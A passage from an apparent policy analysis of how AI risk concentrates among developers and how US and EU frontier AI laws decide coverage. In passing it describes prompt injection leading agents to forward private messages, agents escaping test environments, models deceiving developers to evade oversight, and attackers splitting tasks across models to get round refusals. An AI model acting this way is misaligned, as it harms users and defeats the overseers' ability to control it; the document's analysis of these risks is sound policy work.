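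There are also fewer businesses than websites. The Institute looked closely at 28 of the busier sites and found at least twelve groups of sites that seemed to have a common operator, based on clues such as identical browser icons. About 58 per cent of all 181 sites use one company, Cloudflare, to deliver and protect their pages, although the Institute doesn't suggest that Cloudflare knows what they do.

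Cui and colleagues also estimated which models the 4chan material came from, using a commercial detector that ranks an image's most likely sources. The Stable Diffusion family of open-weight models accounted for 42.4 per cent of the fully synthetic images, and another open-weight model, Wan, for 66.5 per cent of the videos. The people who made the material were harder to rank, because anonymous users wrote 91 per cent of all posts on the board and some of them may be as active as the busiest named users. Sixty-one users who posted under a name and shared at least five items were responsible for 20.7 per cent of all the material, and the busiest of them posted 780 items.

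The base models are a weaker target than these figures suggest, because their developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A measure can still cover new releases, or the sites that host adapted versions. Users on the board had linked to 1,451 adapted models described as sexually explicit, and 98.7 per cent of these links led to a single archive. Of the models in that archive, 63 per cent had already been deleted at least once by the site that first hosted them. Risk can therefore be highly concentrated where a measure can no longer reach it.

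### Many agents on a few base models

According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of AI agent deployments depend on three providers of foundation models, so the largest of the three must supply at least about 27 per cent. Thousands of businesses run agents, which makes the risk look more widely spread than it is.

Companies typically build AI agents by renting a finished model, which is the same for every customer, and adding their own instructions, data and tools, such as access to email. The agents therefore share the model's faults. If a hidden sentence on a web page can trick one company's agent into forwarding private messages, the same sentence will often work on other agents built on that model. A faulty update can also reach all of them at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists such correlated failures among the dangers of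 networks of agents, where a small change in the agents can dramatically affect the whole group.

Suppose 100 companies each run one agent, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year. The expected number of failures is one, whether or not the agents share a fault. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they all come from one fault in a common model, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 agents fail together.

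A hundred simultaneous failures can do more than a hundred times the damage of one. A hospital whose scheduling agent fails can send patients elsewhere, unless every nearby hospital has the same problem. Similarly, an insurer that can pay one claim a year may not survive a hundred at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that arise when an upstream model provider fails.

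Some faults come from the way a customer sets up an agent, not from the model. If an employee gives an agent permission to delete the customer database, for example, the fault is limited to that company. The share of risk that a rule for the three providers would cover therefore depends on how much of the harm comes from their models and how much from customers' setups. The 80 per cent figure is a share of deployments, so it doesn't show how the harm divides between the two.

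### Why incident counts can mislead

Incident reports can mislead about which developers are riskiest, because a developer appears in them only if something goes wrong, somebody notices, and somebody makes it public. For example, a developer that runs thousands of demanding security tests and lets outsiders read the logs is likely to find and report cases where an agent gets out of a test environment and into another organisation's computers. A developer that tests very little may have no such cases to report, however its agents behave.

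Suppose one developer has 10 such incidents in a year, notices 80 per cent of them and publishes 90 per cent of those it notices. The public learns of about seven. Another developer has 40 incidents, notices 10 per cent and publishes half of those, so the public learns of two. The first developer looks more than three times as dangerous, although the second had four times as many incidents.

If the Future of Life Institute's reviewers are right, developers differ widely in how hard they look for problems and how much they disclose. The reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. For information sharing, the first three received a B+ or B−, and no other developer did better than Meta's D+. A list of self-reported incidents would therefore probably feature the leading American developers even if their agents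 were no more dangerous than anyone else's. Those developers could also appear on it because their agents are more capable and cause more trouble. The list would be good evidence that such incidents happen, but weak evidence that a few developers account for most of them.

Research on fake sexual images shows how large this kind of bias can be. In earlier studies, non-celebrities made up 4.7 per cent of the targets, but Cui and colleagues put the figure at 55.8 per cent on 4chan. Part of the increase is probably real, since making such an image now takes a single photograph instead of about twenty. But earlier researchers had mostly studied marketplaces and model libraries, where publishers prefer celebrities. One of these, MrDeepFakes, allowed only celebrities. On 4chan, users request the images they want, and three-quarters of their requests were for non-celebrities.

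Trout and colleagues compare incidents with usage, which corrects for a developer's size but not for how hard it looks for problems. To correct for that, developers would have to publish the number of tests they ran along with the number of incidents, or an outside body would have to run the same tests on every developer's agents. Trout and colleagues also call for mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. Mandatory disclosure would reduce the difference in what developers publish, but it wouldn't cover incidents they failed to notice.

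### Methane leaks and ranking in advance

Researchers have directly measured how concentrated methane emissions are among their sources. In *California's Methane Super-Emitters* (2019), Duren and colleagues flew an imaging spectrometer, which detects methane from the sunlight the gas absorbs, over more than 272,000 pieces of infrastructure at sites such as oil fields, landfills and dairies. They found 564 strong sources, or 0.2 per cent of what they surveyed. The largest tenth of these released roughly 60 per cent of the emissions from all 564, which corresponds to an α of about 1.3 in the Pareto formula. Emissions from all 564 were equivalent to 34 to 46 per cent of California's official methane total. The largest tenth, some 56 sources, therefore emitted the equivalent of between a fifth and just over a quarter of that total, which is a large share for so few sources but much less than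 the 60 per cent figure suggests on its own.

The aircraft could find these sources without the operators' help, and the researchers used the same method everywhere, so a careful landfill operator didn't look worse for having inspected his own site. The survey missed leaks too small for the instrument to detect, but these matter less when the aim is to find the largest. A kilogram of methane does about the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from, so the sources were easy to rank. Because leaks recur or continue for long periods, the researchers could return to check on them.

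AI risk has few of these advantages. A teenager's suicide, a fake nude and a stolen password can't be measured in a common unit, and the records that would reveal many harms are private. A catastrophe that has never happened can't be counted. Nudify websites are perhaps the closest equivalent to methane leaks, since anyone can find them with a search engine and estimate their traffic from outside.

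Some parts of AI risk can still be ranked before harm occurs. Developers can test a model's capabilities before releasing it, and estimates of use are available within weeks. Trout and colleagues want insurers to set prices partly by testing AI agents, because claims data will always lag behind the technology. Cyber insurers can do something similar by hiring people to try to break into a client's network.

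It is hard to predict which developer will be careless. xAI ranked fourth of eight companies in the winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, yet that winter its assistant, Grok, posted millions of sexualised images. Web traffic would have been a poor guide too, since Grok received only 3.5 per cent of visits to the seven assistants in January.

A narrower check might have worked better. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Conger and colleagues that earlier nudifying tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. All three features were visible before the images spread, and a tester could have checked in an afternoon whether Grok would refuse to undress a stranger in a photo. Ranking products for one harm is probably more realistic than ranking companies for risk in general.

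## How rules decide which developers and models are covered

Companies need to know whether a law covers them, and courts need something they can check, so legislators choose a criterion that stands in for risk instead of writing "the riskiest developers" into the law. The criteria in use are the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, its spending on AI research, the model's performance in tests, and a decision by an authority. Each covers some developers that pose little danger and leaves out some that pose a lot. Leaving out a dangerous developer lowers the risk share s in the formula. Covering a harmless one barely changes s, but it takes up the company's and the regulator's time.

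### The laws and bills side by side

California, New York and Illinois have nearly the same law. California's SB 53 in AGORA's copy, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 training operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model must publish a transparency report with each new one, report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

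The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and each higher tier carries the duties of those below it. The bill would also override the three state laws on the subjects it covers.

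| Rule | Status | Models | Companies with these duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500m a year | Safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP, with a link to New York | Revenue above $500m a year | Safety framework, filing with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500m a year | Safety framework and yearly audit, both from 2028 |
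| EU AI Act, systemic risk | In force | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; others by capability or designation | Any provider of such a model | Assessing and reducing systemic risks |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | Bill | Above 10^26 FLOP | Any developer | Transparency and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Bill | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over three years, revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI spending | Safety framework, yearly audit |
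| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Bill | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over three years, revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |
| Anthropic's draft bill (thresholds from its June 2026 framework) | Private draft | "Very large" models | AI revenue above $500m or AI research above $1bn a year | Regular review by outside evaluators |

The rules also differ in the harms they address. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The EU rules include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, for example, while the state laws deal only with catastrophes. The sexualised images that Grok posted would therefore not have counted as a safety incident under any of the state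 laws.

Few sources count the developers that each rule covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten, a rough guide to how many could face the heaviest duties. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer on SB 53, counts only three models above the law's thresholds. That count is doubtful, because the explainer also says California's Attorney General can change the law's definitions, a power the enacted law doesn't contain.

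The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, and another 126 that might be. That threshold is 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the one for systemic risk, so the extra duties for systemic-risk models apply to far fewer models.

### Training compute

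Compute became the usual criterion because it used to predict capability well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could use the resources that went into a training run to estimate roughly what it would produce. They could also see who was preparing a large run, because it needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity.

There is less justification for the specific threshold of 10^26 operations. California uses the same figure as President Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded (DLA Piper, 2025). Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss this figure in SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They know of no research showing that models above the threshold are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters mostly defended the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

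In September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1 did much better than other frontier models, particularly in mathematics and coding, and a far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of them at coding. Experts disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, even though the bill's threshold was meant for the next generation of models and o1-mini was one of the first.

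Over time, a fixed compute threshold can also cover too many companies. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, and smaller developers' compute grows at the same rate. A company that uses a tenth as much compute as the leader will cross any fixed threshold about 20 months after the leader does, and a company that uses a hundredth as much will cross it about 40 months after. A rule that covered three companies when it passed might then cover dozens, most of them well behind the frontier.

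Compute is also hard to measure. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to have an older model write practice questions for it. The total is above the American threshold only if the operations used to write the practice questions count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same problem with training runs that crash and restart, and with models that keep learning after release. Two states whose laws have identical wording could decide these cases differently.

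*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends pairing any threshold with a way to update it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions of covered developers and models. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify whether it applies.

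Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would help when cheaper computing pushes harmless models over the thresholds. If smaller models became dangerous, however, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### Revenue and research spending

Before the RAISE Act took effect, New York changed the test for which developers the law covers. The original version covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version uses California's revenue test.

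Revenue is easy to check and indicates how much regulation a company can afford, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the company's models are. California's law uses revenue fairly explicitly as a measure of resources, since the Department of Technology's yearly review is meant to keep the top tier focused on "well-resourced" developers. Spending on AI research is more closely related to the activity that creates the risk. Small differences in how a rule combines revenue and research spending can change which developers it covers. Three hypothetical developers illustrate this, each of which has trained a model large enough to meet every rule's size threshold.

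| Hypothetical developer | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product that spends $3bn a year on AI research | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered |
| Open-weight developer with $40m of revenue and $600m of AI spending a year | Basic duties | "Large" | Not covered |
| Retailer with $50bn of revenue a year that spent $300m on a single model | Heaviest duties | Basic duties | Not covered |

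The laboratory is arguably the most worrying of the three, yet four of the five laws and bills in the table treat it most lightly. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers exclude it because developers must meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. Requiring only one of the two would cover the laboratory, but also the retailer and many other companies that regulators have no special reason to focus on. Anthropic's framework avoids covering those companies by counting only revenue from AI.

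The FRONTIER Act's definition of spending includes money for security and evaluation. A developer that spends more on safety therefore reaches the higher tiers sooner, though the effect is probably small at these amounts.

### Tested capability

The most direct criterion is what a model can do. The AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if suitable tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to take the same approach. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, write a definition based on capabilities relevant to each risk and update it regularly.

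Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that rules can decide who is covered by testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Developers also see the results first, so they have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new duties. Less testing would be a serious loss, because much of what the public knows about these risks comes from developers' own tests.

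Rules that depend on test results can also take effect too late, because a model acquires its abilities during training and its developer may not test for them until later. If a law required strong protection against theft only after a model had passed a hacking test, thieves could steal the model before anyone ran the test.

Capability tests seem more useful once some other criterion has brought a developer under the rules. The state laws already select large developers by compute and revenue, then require each to set capability thresholds and explain what it will do when a model reaches one. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead have the government run the tests. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

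### Designation by an authority

The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the model's size, its training data, the computation used and the kinds of input and output it handles. A model like o1-mini is a natural candidate for designation.

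Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. The company can argue at the same time that its model doesn't belong in the class. No such duty applies to a model below the threshold whose capabilities nobody has recognised. Designation matters most for these models, and the Commission has to find them by other means.

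Designation can also be opaque. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. Officials can use such a power on any model that worries them, but developers can't plan for it, and nobody outside government can tell whether officials chose the right models.

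The FRONTIER Act would replace this practice with a narrower power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court. Under Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model.

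The FRONTIER Act's emergency power applies only to models above 10^26 operations. The Secretary could not use this power on a smaller model, however strong the evidence that the model was dangerous.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules to stop using the properties of models to determine which developers are covered. Ball co-wrote the proposal before he joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one.

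One argument for basing coverage on a developer's spending is that training methods can go out of date in months, while the list of companies at the frontier, and roughly what they spend, changes much more slowly. Legislators without technical knowledge can also follow a list of companies more easily than training methods. A high spending threshold exempts start-ups and lets a small regulator concentrate on a few companies.

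Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers, because a widely used model needs constant monitoring as people find new ways to attack it. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. It makes sense to approve each drug individually, since a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does afterwards.

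Some dangers don't come from any one model. An employee might sell the secret of a much more efficient training method to a foreign government, or sabotage the systems that protect the company's most important work. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart, such as a highly capable agent with little knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model with a lot. A rule that applies to each model separately could miss all of these dangers.

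A company-based rule also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. If a developer changes its chatbot every week, a rule that requires a report for each new model has to define which changes are large enough to require one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

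The state laws already regulate companies as well as models. One large model brings a developer under the law, and some of the duties then concern the company's conduct, such as how it governs itself and protects its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step. But developers only have to apply the safety framework to their frontier models, so a company's smaller models can remain outside it.

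A company could try to split its research among subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act already guard against this by counting affiliated companies together. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tactics in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that an attempt would be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier.

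They are more troubled by the objection that a rule for the largest companies will miss much of the risk if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer. They would still regulate the frontier, because new dangers are likely to appear there first, and would spend heavily on protecting infrastructure from models the rule doesn't cover. In terms of the formula, they accept that s may fall and propose to reduce the uncovered harm by other means.

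Their case also depends on frontier research remaining expensive. They warn that automated research could find training methods that need much less compute, which would make a compute threshold useless. But such methods could also reduce the spending needed. A $1 billion spending threshold would not cover a company that matched the leading developers for $200 million, just as SB 1047 would not have covered o1-mini.

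Critics of the FRONTIER Act worry more about competition. Amuse on X, a conservative opinion newsletter, argues that if only a few outside bodies are licensed to assess developers, established companies can withstand the delays but a laboratory with a dozen engineers cannot. The newsletter acknowledges that only developers in the top tier need such an assessor. A laboratory that small would not need one until it earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI within three years. The objection is stronger for a company about to enter the top tier, which would have to find an assessor while competing with much larger rivals.

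The main alternative, regulating particular uses of AI, can be much broader. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI materially affected access to jobs or services. By their reading, it could have applied to an employer who used a chatbot to help write a job advertisement. They also point out that users can do little about a model that became deceptive through training.

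### Small models and computation at run time

*Distillation* is the training of a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and distils it into a smaller one with only 2 × 10^25. If only the smaller model's own training counts, it isn't a frontier model in any of the three states, though the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk. The original RAISE Act included distilled models, but the final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

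How much this matters depends on who makes the copy. The law still covers a large developer that distils its own model, so a regulator at least knows whom to ask, but a smaller rival that trains on the large model's answers may never meet the threshold for coverage.

The American thresholds also don't count the computation used to run a finished model. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they run for longer before answering. A developer can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on the same problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is less dangerous than one large model.

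Adding run-time computation to the total would work badly, because a harmless chatbot with 100 million users would soon pass any threshold. Counting the computation spent on a single task would be more sensible, but a user could stay under the threshold by splitting the task into smaller ones.

### Open-weight developers with little revenue

The state laws cover an open-weight developer whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, but it doesn't need a safety framework if it earns less than $500 million a year. A company that gives its model away can easily earn less than that. The lighter duties are awkward here because the developer cannot recall the weights if it later discovers a danger, so careful assessment before release is especially valuable.

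People who modify the model are mostly outside the rules too. In the EU, they take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25 operations. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this limit, and someone who only wants to remove a model's safeguards would probably need far less.

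In New York, companies that only use, host, or build applications on other developers' models do not count as frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

### Internal use before release

The state laws require a transparency report only when a developer *deploys* a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. A developer can use a model internally for months before deploying it, for instance to write code or run experiments. During that time, the model could do harm by escaping control, or a thief could steal it.

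Large frontier developers have some duties before then. Their frameworks must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't see these summaries.

Smaller frontier developers don't have to send these summaries. The laboratory with no product, from the earlier example, spends $3 billion a year on AI research. But it has no revenue and uses its models only internally, so it would not have to publish transparency reports or send summaries. Its main remaining duties would be to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements.

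The duty to report incidents is narrow. The three state laws treat the theft of an unreleased model's weights, or loss of control over a model, as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, either event would count even if nobody were hurt. All four texts count a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

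The FRONTIER Act would also impose stricter oversight on the largest companies. Their licensed assessors could inspect internal records at any time and would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend internal use as well as release.

### Do companies stay just below the line?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that unclear definitions of compute give developers a reason to keep models just below a threshold. Regulators who suspect this may start auditing training runs, at considerable cost and with little gain in safety. The argument is plausible, but they give no example of a company that has kept a model just below a threshold.

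The usual way to test whether developers keep models below a compute threshold to avoid the rules would be to look for an unusual number of models slightly under it. This is hard when outsiders don't know how much compute a model used. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether o1 had crossed 10^26 operations. Even a cluster of models below the threshold might have another cause, such as the size of a typical data centre.

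The benefit of staying below the threshold also varies. In the three states, a company that has trained one model above 10^26 remains a frontier developer, so keeping its next model at 9 × 10^25 exempts only that model. A company that has never trained a model above 10^26 avoids the law altogether. In the EU, staying below the threshold is a less reliable way to avoid coverage because the Commission can designate the model anyway.

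### Insurance for the few largest developers

A coverage rule can also determine who has to buy insurance. A broad mandate might require 10,000 businesses that use AI to carry $1 million of liability insurance each, while a narrow one might require five frontier developers to carry $10 billion each.

The broad mandate provides $10 billion of cover in total, but very little of it is available for any one accident. If one business's agent causes $2 billion of damage, that business's policy pays $1 million. Under the narrow mandate, the developer's policy could pay for all of the damage if the developer was liable. Without a mandate, developers may buy too little cover, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A company worth $5 billion has little financial reason to insure against $50 billion of damage.

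A narrow mandate could also improve safety more than a broad one. An insurer with $10 billion at stake in one client can afford to send in engineers and insist on changes, while one with 10,000 small clients will probably send them a questionnaire. Because many agents run on a few base models, one fix by a developer may protect thousands of businesses.

Insurers may not be willing to sell such policies. If they follow Trout and colleagues' advice to exclude upstream failures for now, they won't cover some of the losses that a narrow mandate is meant to address. Governments might have to take on part of the risk. A mandate for five companies would also leave out a sixth that built a dangerous model cheaply. For ordinary accidents, such as an agent leaking a client's records, the broad mandate may be the better choice, since $1 million will often cover the loss.

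## When harm moves to uncovered models

A coverage rule decides which models must have safeguards, but people can still use a model without them. Open-weight models are the main worry because their safeguards are easy to remove. In the formula, the displacement term, d, represents how much harm moves this way. Nobody has measured it directly for frontier AI, so an evaluator has to infer it from what people do after a covered model refuses their requests.

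### From a refusal to another model

Suppose a covered model refuses to help 100 people with a cyberattack. Of these, 80 keep looking, 60 of those hear of an uncovered model that will help, 40 of those get it running, and 20 of those find it capable enough for the job. Only these 20 can go on to cause harm with an uncovered model, so displacement is 20 per cent if all 100 would have done the same amount of damage.

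That is well below the 37.5 per cent at which the targeted measure lost its advantage in the example of three developers out of ten. But if the uncovered model improves until all 40 people who can run it find it good enough, displacement rises to 40 per cent and the advantage disappears, even if nobody becomes more persistent or better informed.

Counting people can also badly understate the harm that moves, because the people who persist are probably the most dangerous. Suppose ten of the 100 are professional criminals who would cause 80 per cent of the damage. If all ten switch, along with ten of the 90 amateurs, the number who move is still 20, but they account for 82 per cent of the damage.

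### Awareness, switching costs and combined models

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine when a company could lower its safeguards without adding to the total risk, given that a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. For misuse, they say, bad actors would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. These three conditions also bear on whether harm moves to uncovered models.

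If all three conditions hold and attackers are persistent, all the misuse moves to uncovered models, and safeguards on the covered model prevent none of it. Where any of the conditions fails, the safeguards still prevent some misuse.

Williams and colleagues call the awareness condition questionable, since a would-be attacker may use the best-known model without realising that a more obscure one would help more. This is plausible for someone acting alone with little technical knowledge, but less so for criminal hackers. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. By late that month, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, according to a security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Public safety tests probably raise awareness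 too, because attackers can read reports meant to warn defenders about capable models with weak safeguards and learn which ones to download.

Williams and colleagues think switching models is also easy in most cases, though moving from a closed model to an open one can be harder. The largest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary computer, so a user has to rent hardware or find a company that hosts the model. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

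Money is not much of an obstacle. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same amount of text would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models, though V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network.

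Governments could deliberately make it harder to switch to uncovered models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the United States should ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. Most people get such models from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and American law can reach both. He quotes the usual objection, from the reporter Tony Peng, that copies spread around the world in minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate users. A ban on hosting would deter casual users but would hardly slow down a professional who had saved a copy, so both men may well be right about different people. For now the question is hypothetical, because the American government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

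Williams and colleagues consider the third condition, that combining models brings no benefit, the least likely to hold. If a covered model is better at finding flaws and an uncovered one is better at writing convincing emails, an attacker who loses the first can't fully replace it with the second, so displacement is less than complete. But an attacker can also combine models to get around the covered model's safeguards, by giving it the hard but innocent-looking pieces of a job and taking only the pieces it would refuse to the uncovered model. In that case the covered model never prevented the harm, and an evaluator should record this as lower efficacy, since they might otherwise count the same failure twice.

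All three conditions concern people who are trying to do harm. Accidental harm moves to another model only if a safeguard annoys ordinary users enough that they switch to a product with weaker safeguards. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for it, so a safeguard that improves the advice gives him no reason to leave. Loss of control can happen without a user, so a safeguard against it doesn't send anybody to another model.

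### How far behind open-weight models are

The last step, finding that the uncovered model is capable enough, changes fastest. Several groups have estimated by how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures the lag in general capability, and its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measures the lag in hacking ability. AISI has measured the lag only in hacking ability.

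| Estimate | Capability | Open-weight models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's earlier estimate, cited by Edwards and Emberson | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
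| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Edwards and Emberson use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they take the best open-weight model available and find the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time between the two dates is the lag for that day, and the four-month figure is the average of these daily lags.

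The "not significantly better" test is generous. It recalculates the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. If the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. The choice makes such a difference because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model of the spring, a score of 151.6 with a range of 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models.

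There are two other reasons to think four months is too short. First, open-weight models may do better on public benchmarks than on unfamiliar tasks. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although some of the difference could come from hosting companies that run open models badly. Second, Edwards and Emberson note that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, which then don't appear in the index. These unreleased models matter when evaluating a measure that restricts a model's release, because uncovered models have to catch up with the restricted model itself. For a rule that puts safeguards on public models, the gap between public models is the right one to use.

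AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February. AISI also put the models into simulated company networks. The main one requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because real networks have people defending them.

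The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American testing body, broadly agreed. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The table can't be read as a trend, because AISI and Barry used different tests and different models. AISI's own figures suggest that the gap in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but this doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The figures also don't apply to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A lag in months describes how quickly open models have matched past progress, which may be a poor guide after a sudden jump. AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns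 that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match them.

### What a few months are worth

Once uncovered models catch up, determined attackers can switch to them, so a measure on the covered models mainly delays harm. If a harm would occur 100 times a month, delaying it by four months prevents 400 cases, and those cases don't occur later instead. The benefit is larger when people use the time to make themselves harder to attack.

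Software flaws are the clearest example. Say a new closed model can find a certain kind of flaw, its developer gives it only to defenders, and the owners of vulnerable systems patch half of the remaining systems every three months. The fraction still exposed after t months is

0.5^(t/3)

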